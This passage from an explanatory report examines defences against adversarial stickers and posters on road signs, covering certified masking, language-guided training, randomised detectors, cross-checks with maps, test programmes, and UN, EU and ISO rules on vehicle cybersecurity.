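The 85.7% may also overstate accuracy under the strongest attack, because the attack tested was not adaptive. The researchers computed each patch on the undefended network and placed it at a random position. An attacker who chose the position and took the masks into account might lower accuracy further, but could not push the ResNet-50 below the certified 60.0% on these images.

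The full defence lowers accuracy on unaltered signs to 93.7%, from 99.2% for an undefended ResNet-50, but raises accuracy under the computed patches by 9.1 points. If every error mattered equally, the defence would be worthwhile only if attackers had altered more than about 38% of signs. Even if a perfect attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, the defence's certified accuracy of 60% would make it worthwhile only if more than about 8% of signs had been altered. On today's roads, the extra errors on unaltered signs would almost certainly outnumber the attacks prevented, though voting over several frames could correct some of those errors.

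### What the certificate does not cover

The proof applies to one square patch of at most the stated size. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would fit inside such a patch, but many of the printed attacks would not. The patches by Zhao and colleagues, for example, covered 20% to 25% of the sign.

A defender can plan for larger patches by using larger masks, but certified accuracy falls. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of photographs against a patch covering 2% of the image, 46.1% against one covering about 8% and 20.5% against one covering a quarter. Long, thin patches are also harder to defend against. When the patch could be any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, certified accuracy was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a square covering 1%.

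Defending against several stickers requires even more masking. For two patches, PatchCleanser covers parts of the image with pairs of masks in the first round, so certification has to check combinations of up to four masks. With a set of 36 masks, there are about 67,000 combinations. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. DorPatch, an attack that He, Ma and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, uses distributed patches designed to withstand masking and evade certified defences.

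The certificate does not cover full-sign posters, shadows, projected light or infrared spots, because these can change pixels across the whole sign. It also does not cover the detector that finds the sign. If a sticker makes the detector draw its box slightly differently, the pixels outside the patch change too, and the proof no longer applies to the resulting crop. In tests by Wu, Guo and colleagues, ObjectSeeker, a related masking defence for detectors, took 96.6 times as long per image as an undefended detector.

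### Training with descriptions of signs

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried to make sign classifiers more robust without training them on attacks. Their method, LAMDA, uses a vision-language model to describe each kind of sign in a sentence, such as "White sign, red border, number 50". A second model converts the descriptions and sign names into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

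The classifier then trains on ordinary sign images with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{description}} + \mu L_{\text{name}}.$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The description term penalises the network if its internal representation of an image is closer to another sign's description than to the correct sign's description. The name term teaches it which signs have similar names. Setting both weights to 1 worked best. After training, the language components are no longer needed, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

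LAMDA improved accuracy under shadows, altered lighting and RP2 patches for all four networks on both GTSRB and LISA. On GTSRB, accuracy rose by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points under shadows but by only 1.9 to 5.1 points under RP2. ResNet-18 improved the most under shadows but still misread about a quarter of the shadowed signs. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with irrelevant text, its accuracy under shadows fell 6.4 points below ordinary training, which suggests that the content of the descriptions matters.

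All four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on unaltered signs, well above the 99.71% record on the official leaderboard, which raises a doubt about the GTSRB results. The same physical signs may have appeared in both training and test images, as may also have happened in the earlier paper that split its images at random. The comparison between methods could still be fair, since they all used the same data.

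The physical test used only four photographs of one 35 mph sign, with RP2 patches covering about 19% of it. The four networks read 12 of 16 cases correctly after LAMDA training, compared with 6 after ordinary training. Even if all the readings were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The attacks in these experiments were transfer attacks, computed on two other networks, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN. MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. LAMDA adds little overhead and may help against an attacker who cannot study the car's software, but whether it would resist one who can is unknown.

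### Changing the detector with every frame

AdROD makes it harder for an attacker to know which detector the patch must fool. It starts with an ordinary detector and uses a second network, called a HyperNetwork, to generate new variants of that detector from random numbers. An attacker who computes and prints a patch before these variants exist cannot tailor it to them.

Generating every parameter of a detector would require an enormous HyperNetwork. AdROD instead generates a small correction to each layer's existing weights $\Theta$:

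$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA.$$

If a layer has 100 by 100 weights, $B$ can be 100 by 4 and $A$ 4 by 100, so the HyperNetwork generates 800 numbers instead of 10,000. For the detector in the main tests, this reduced the HyperNetwork from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

AdROD also scrambles the image each variant receives, rearranging the pixels within every 4 by 4 block in an order set by the same random numbers. It trains the variants only on unaltered images scrambled in this way. Against a SysAdv patch on stop signs, changing the weights alone reduced the attack's success rate from 72.8% to 61.3%, scrambling alone reduced it to 49.8%, and using both reduced it to 19.5%.

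The system can run in two modes. AdROD-I runs ten variants on every frame and combines their results with those of the ordinary detector. Weak detections are often false alarms, so AdROD-I keeps a weak detection only if the variants' results for it differ widely, which may mean that a patch works against some variants but not others. AdROD-II normally runs only the ordinary detector and tracks the objects it detects. If a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames, AdROD-II runs the variants one at a time until one of them detects it again.

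The table compares AdROD-I with other defences against patches that Wu, Guo and colleagues computed on the undefended detector and pasted into photographs.

| Defence | Stop sign | Traffic light | Car | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 72.9% | 91.3% | 1 |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19.0% | 48.3% | 61.4% | 1 |
| ObjectSeeker | 65.1% | 51.2% | 91.3% | 96.6 |
| AdROD-I | 19.5% | 20.2% | 24.7% | 13.1 |

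AdROD-I did as well as adversarial training on the object used in that training, and much better on the others. SAC did better than AdROD-I on traffic lights, where it cut the attack's success rate to 13.1%. On photographs without an attack, AdROD-I's mean average precision was 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the ordinary detector.

In the outdoor test, the printed SysAdv patch hid the stop sign from the ordinary detector at close range. Over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in only 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II.

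The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge, where another team recorded the sign from a car travelling at 20 km/h. One patch fooled the ordinary detector in 75.9% of frames, AdROD-I in 31.0% and AdROD-II in 34.5%. For a second patch, the rates were 71.9%, 21.9% and 34.4%. These percentages correspond to about 30 frames per patch, so the difference between AdROD-I and AdROD-II could easily be chance.

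Running ten variants slowed AdROD-I to 5.4 frames per second on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, compared with 66.9 for the ordinary detector. At that rate, a car going 40 km/h would travel about 2 metres between frames. AdROD-II had almost no effect on speed when there was no attack and averaged 13.9 frames per second during one.

In simulation, a car with AdROD-I stopped for the patched sign at every speed up to 40 km/h, even when the software processed only 5 frames per second. A car with AdROD-II occasionally failed to stop at 40 km/h, more often at low frame rates, because AdROD-II has to track the sign before it can detect that the sign has disappeared. It may never activate if the patch hides the sign from the start.

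Unlike the LAMDA study, this one included adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how AdROD works and could generate variants but could not predict the random numbers used on the road. The best attack raised the success rate only from 19.5% to 25.7%. An attack that also tried to make the variants agree with one another did worse.

This is encouraging, but the adaptive attacks may have been too weak. When the attacker optimised the patch against ten variants instead of two, the success rate fell from 25.7% to 15.3% against AdROD-I, and from 62.1% to 22.2% even against the ordinary detector. Using more variants should tell the attacker more about the defence, so the drop suggests that the search for a good patch failed. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several defences based on randomness only appeared robust because the attacks on them had been poorly optimised. Longer or better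 searches might find stronger patches against AdROD too.

AdROD protects only real objects, and Wu, Guo and colleagues say that it does not address attacks that create a false sign. Those attacks were the easier kind against cars that remember what they detect. AdROD's rule for rescuing weak detections could even make them easier, because a poster that fools some of the variants would produce the same disagreement as a real sign under attack.

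## Safeguards around the model, testing and legal duties

No defence built into the model catches every attack. The car's other systems can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing the detector's output with earlier frames, a map, other sensors and the type of road. When these sources disagree, the car needs a rule for which to follow, and an attacker can often exploit that rule.

### Waiting for several frames to agree

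A car can wait until it has detected a sign several times before acting on it. Suppose the detector reports the sign in any one frame with probability $q$, and the car accepts the sign after at least $k$ reports in $n$ frames. If the frames are independent, the car accepts the sign with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,q^{j}(1-q)^{n-j}.$$

If a patch hides our stop sign in 90% of frames, $q$ is 0.1. A poster that causes a false detection in only 10% of frames gives the same $q$, so the car is as likely to accept the false sign as the patched real one.

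| Reports needed in ten frames | Chance of accepting the sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |

A car that needs only one report of a sign will usually detect the real sign despite the patch, but it will usually also mistake the poster for a real sign. If it needs three reports, it will usually ignore the poster but miss the patched sign. The carmaker has to decide which error is worse for each type of sign. On a road the percentages would differ, because a printed pattern tends to work or fail for many frames in a row.

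Spatial memorisation makes a brief detection error more serious. If a poster fools the detector from 40 metres away, the false sign can stay in the car's memory even if the detector correctly ignores the poster at 10 metres.

The car could delete a stored sign when closer views no longer confirm it, but then a patch could make it delete a real one. In AdROD's outdoor test, the printed patch worked only at close range, so a car following this rule might have detected the stop sign in time and then deleted it. It would be safer to delete a sign only on positive evidence, such as a clear view of an advertisement in the same place.

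### Comparing the camera with a map

A map that lists stop signs gives the car a second source that a sticker cannot change. The car can stop if either source reports a sign, or only if both do. As an invented example, suppose that without an attacker the camera misses 2% of real stop signs and the map lacks 3%. Where there is no stop sign, the camera falsely reports a sign 0.5% of the time and the map does so 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that the two sources err independently.

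| Outcome | Stop if either reports a sign | Stop only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign missed, no attack | 0.06% | 4.9% |
| Real sign missed, patch hides it from the camera | 3% | 100% |
| False sign accepted, no attack | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| False sign accepted, poster fools the camera | 100% | 1% |

Stopping on either report protects well against hiding attacks and not at all against appearing attacks. Requiring both has the opposite effect.

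Roadworks cause errors under both rules, even without an attacker. If workers put up a temporary stop sign, a car that stops only when the camera and map agree will drive through it, because the map does not list it. If they take down a permanent sign, a car that needs only one source will still stop there, because the sign is still on the map. A carmaker can reduce these errors by recording when a car last confirmed each map entry and by giving the camera more weight near cones and barriers.

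The car also needs to know its position to use the map. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity, lists forged satellite-positioning messages as a threat. An attacker who shifted the car's estimated position could make it look up the wrong junction. This takes more equipment than putting a sticker on a sign, and the car's cameras and wheel sensors may reveal the shift.

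### More cameras, lidar and infrared filters

A second camera adds limited protection because both cameras look at the same altered sign. If an attack fools each camera half the time and their errors are independent, it fools both a quarter of the time. But when both cameras feed the same software from nearly the same position, their errors will mostly coincide, and the attack may fool both almost half the time.

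The second camera is more useful if the attack affects it differently from the first. If only one camera has an infrared filter, the car could detect an infrared attack when the two disagree, and it could still use the unfiltered camera to see at night. Comparing the cameras would not expose a printed sticker, which looks much the same with or without the filter.

The two patches that worked on one production car failed on another, so a car with two independently developed detectors might catch some patches that fool one of them. However, patches sometimes fool several detectors at once, and the second detector needs extra computing power.

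A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart hits a sign 50 metres away at points about 9 cm apart, which puts eight or nine points across a sign 75 cm wide. That is enough to confirm a flat plate of roughly the right size. Road signs have reflective surfaces that return much more laser light than ordinary paper, so lidar may help detect a paper poster, but not a few stickers on a genuine sign.

### Whether the sign makes sense on this road

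A car can catch some misreadings by checking them against a simple list of the country's legal speed limits. This check would have caught the limits of 5 and 100 mph that cars displayed in Thatcham Research's British road test.

A list of speed limits in use would not have caught the 85 mph reading of McAfee's taped sign, because a toll road in Texas has that limit. The software would also have to know that the car was not on that road. Even then, an attacker could choose a wrong limit that is plausible for the road, such as 45 mph instead of 35.

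A strict check can also reject genuine signs. For example, it could dismiss a 20 mph limit on a motorway as an error when the limit is there because people are working in the next lane. As with the map, the check is least reliable for temporary signs, which may be the most important ones to obey.

### The cost of false alarms

Each of these comparisons can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose a check wrongly flags an ordinary sign in 0.1% of frames. The camera records 20 frames a second, each sign is in view for 3 seconds, and the car passes 100 signs a day. If each frame counts separately, the number of false alarms per day is

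$$0.001 \times 20 \times 3 \times 100 = 6.$$

Counting alarms by sign instead of by frame barely changes this. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of a sign's 60 frames triggers an alarm is $1 - 0.999^{60}$, or 5.8%, so about six of the 100 signs would trigger one. Sato and colleagues' laser detector had a similar false alarm rate, if each of their test cases counts as one sign.

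Requiring an alarm in two consecutive frames would greatly reduce false alarms if the errors were independent. A sign's 60 frames contain 59 consecutive pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a double error, so the car would raise a false alarm about once in 170 days. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a faded or unusually mounted sign may look suspicious in every frame. If all the errors came from such signs, one sign in 1,000 would trigger an alarm throughout its 3 seconds in view, and requiring more frames would not prevent it. The driver would meet such a sign every ten days on average, or every day if it stood on the way to work.

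Attacks are so rare that most alarms would be false even with a good check. Suppose attackers have altered one sign in 100,000 and the check catches every one. With a false alarm rate of 5.8% per sign, there would be about 5,800 false alarms for each real attack. With the two-frame rule, there would still be about six false alarms per attack if errors were independent.

### Responding to a disagreement

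Most alarms would be false, so the car's first response should do little harm if nothing is wrong. That rules out hard braking, which endangers the people travelling behind.

If the map lists a stop sign that the camera has not detected, the car can start slowing gently and alert the driver. At 30 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes comfortably needs about 47 metres to stop. The warning therefore has to come while the sign is still small in the image, when the camera may not yet have detected even an unaltered sign. Warning the driver every time would be tiresome, so it makes more sense for the car to begin slowing for the mapped sign and warn the driver only if the camera has not detected the sign by the point where it should have.

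If the camera detects a stop sign that is not on the map, braking gently gives the car time to check for a painted stop line or see what other vehicles do. When two speed limit readings differ, the car should slow down gradually and show the driver that the limit is uncertain. If it always chose the lower reading, an attacker could slow it on a motorway with a false low limit.

Attackers can exploit a driverless car's cautious response. If the car pulls over whenever its sources of information disagree, someone can stop it with a sticker, even though its other safeguards keep it from running the stop sign. Remote staff could help it continue, but if each car raised six false alarms a day, a fleet of 1,000 would send them 6,000 requests a day.

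### A test programme from computer to road

Digital tests can cover thousands of images quickly, while a drive past a printed sign takes minutes and covers one set of conditions. It therefore makes sense to find as many weaknesses as possible on a computer, then use road tests to check which of them matter in practice.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the attacker and the harm | Tests that do not address the stated harm | Attacker's knowledge, access and number of tries, and the highest acceptable failure rate |
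| 2. Measure performance on clean signs and in bad weather | Poor ordinary performance as the cause of later failures | Missed and false signs per 1,000, by sign type and condition |
| 3. Run adaptive digital attacks | Defences that work only against an uninformed attacker | Accuracy under the most damaging attack, for each size of change |
| 4. Render patches in realistic scenes | Attacks that work only on neatly cropped images | Success by distance, compared with a plain patch |
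| 5. Test printed signs | Effects that disappear in printing or filming | Success by distance, angle, light and speed, compared with an unaltered sign |
| 6. Measure the whole vehicle function | Model errors that memory, maps or planning correct | Share of approaches that end in the wrong display or action, with an upper bound |
| 7. Repeat after software updates | Unnoticed loss of protection | Change in each earlier result |

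A safety requirement needs to specify the attacker and the harm, because "resistant to attack" is too vague to test. For AdROD, Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the detector missed an object, misclassified it or placed its box badly. A carmaker also needs to connect the error to driving, for example: "An attacker who owns the same model and can try 50 printed patches must not make the car cross a stop line at 30 mph in more than 1% of approaches."

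If each patch has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who tries 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does. Reporting only the average success rate of 2% would not show how much the risk grows with the number of tries.

Tests on unaltered signs in different weather and light provide the baseline for every later stage. Results for rain, fog, glare and darkness show where the detector is already close to failing, which helps the team choose conditions for later tests. The tests must use physical signs that do not appear in the training images.

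An adaptive digital attack has to account for every part of the defence, including any image cleaning or random changes. Testers should also check that the attack gets stronger with more steps and larger changes. In AdROD's adaptive tests, an attack that used more variants of the detector did worse, which suggests that the search for a patch had failed.

A successful attack at this stage proves that the model has a weakness, but the attack may rely on changes that nobody could print. If the attack fails, that does not prove the model is safe unless the defence is certified against that kind of attack.

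The team can render the same patch onto signs in many road photographs, as the REAP benchmark does. It should repeat the test with a plain grey patch of the same size and position to show how much of the effect comes from the pattern. Simulation tools also have limits. In June 2026, one proposed amendment to the UN's draft rules on automated driving was to make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

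When a team tests printed signs on the road, one drive covers every distance but only one combination of angle, light and speed. Three lanes or roadside positions, three lighting conditions and three speeds make 27 combinations. The team can mount an unaltered sign next to the altered one, as Chen and colleagues did for ShapeShifter. It should publish the results for each distance as well as the average.

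The team should now test the whole production car, with its own camera, memory, map and controls, and record its speed and braking as well as what it displays. Before Wang and colleagues tested four car models, studies of printed attacks on production cars had covered only unnamed cars or systems that accounted for at most 3.8% of US sales in 2023.

Even a run of failed attacks leaves some uncertainty. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below $p$, a team needs $N$ independent failures in a row, where

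$$(1-p)^N \leq 0.05.$$

For a limit of 5%, $N$ is 59, and for 1% it is 299. Testing all 27 combinations 59 times each would take 1,593 drives for a single patch. A carmaker will have to concentrate on the combinations that looked worst in the cheaper tests and explain how it chose them.

A software update can change the detector, the map or the rule for storing signs. Rerunning the old adversarial patches is a useful first check, but they may stop working just because the new model differs from the one used to compute them, even if it is no more secure. The team therefore also has to compute new attacks on the updated model.

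### UN rules on vehicle cybersecurity

No single law sets out such a programme. Among the rules already in force, UN Regulation 155 comes closest. It requires carmakers to test their security measures but lets them decide which attacks to include. It applies through type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle model against the rules before the manufacturer can sell it. The regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page from the vehicle-security company VicOne.

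Under the regulation, the manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, take proportionate measures against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of those measures before approval. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done this. The authority must also run sample tests on a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, focusing on the risks that the assessment rated high.

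Whether these duties cover a sticker on a road sign is debatable. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of threats does not include altered signs. The closest entry is manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. A sticker also changes what a sensor collects, but the entry is listed under physical manipulation of systems, and someone who puts a sticker on a sign never touches the car.

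The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk". After a decade of published attacks, including at least one that changed a car's target speed, a carmaker would struggle to argue that altered signs are irrelevant to a car that acts on signs. It could still rate the risk as low, and the authority's sample might then never include altered signs. The regulation therefore gives a good reason to test altered signs but does not clearly require it.

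After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects cybersecurity performance, which gives some legal support for repeating tests after updates. The vehicle must provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks, but the regulation does not specify that this data must include camera images.

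The regulation suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulation of sensors or transmitted data, much like the cross-checks described above. It lists this mitigation beside threats such as falsified mileage and speed, so the suggestion supports the general approach but doesn't require a car to compare signs with a map.

Many carmakers buy their sign recognition from suppliers, who cannot obtain this approval themselves. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency explains that the carmaker must identify the risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to them. A carmaker that wants a supplier's model tested with adaptive attacks would probably need a contract that requires the supplier to run the tests or provide access to the model.

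### Rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle standards forum voted for the first global rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The binding part, Regulation 185, was still a draft at the end of 2026 and cannot apply before the end of January 2027. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than one fifth object.

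The UN rules cover systems that do all the driving in defined conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over. They exclude ordinary driver assistance, and therefore most of today's cars that read signs. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The system must obey traffic laws, and authorities check whether the tests cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

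This comparison with a human driver could matter for altered signs, because a careful driver would still correctly read a stickered stop sign that a car drives past. An authority could reasonably ask for evidence about such signs if it considers them foreseeable. But according to a Japanese delegate's account in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. That would again leave the choice of attacks to test mainly to the manufacturer.

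The forum also voted on a parallel text for countries that use other approval systems, including the United States, China and Canada. This text is a template and does not bind a country until that country adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that each country should begin its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or explain in writing why it cannot.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, already sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules combine performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A carmaker could cover altered signs in that evidence.

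### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, with measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). It does not set a test method or a pass mark.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems from most of the Act if they are in products covered by the laws listed in Section B of Annex I, which include the EU's regulations on vehicle type approval and general vehicle safety. Articles 107 and 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes further rules under those two regulations. Those rules could therefore require carmakers to protect sign recognition against adversarial examples.

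### Standards and guidance

ISO 21448 (2022), a voluntary international standard, covers hazards that arise when a function works as designed but is not good enough, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. Manufacturers following it look for conditions that trigger such errors and test them. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats, so it does not require testing with adversarial attacks. However, a given sticker on a sign produces the same camera image whether it is vandalism or an attack. A carmaker that tests worn and graffiti-covered signs under this standard will therefore learn something about both, although random graffiti is a much weaker test than a pattern computed to fool the model.

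ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, from setting requirements and choosing training data to monitoring the system in use. Manufacturers following it should support their safety claims with evidence, but they choose which tests to run. Like ISO 21448, it is binding only if a contract, an authority or a law requires manufacturers to follow it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the most detailed official account of the attacks themselves in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), which classifies them by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A sticker on a sign is an evasion attack because it alters the input to a trained model, whereas tampering with the training images is poisoning. A written command to a driving model is a form of prompt injection.

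NIST warns that stronger attacks have defeated many published defences, and says that a sound evaluation must include adaptive attacks. Its guidance is voluntary and not specific to cars. It sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed, so a carmaker that follows it still has to choose that limit and justify it to the approval authority.
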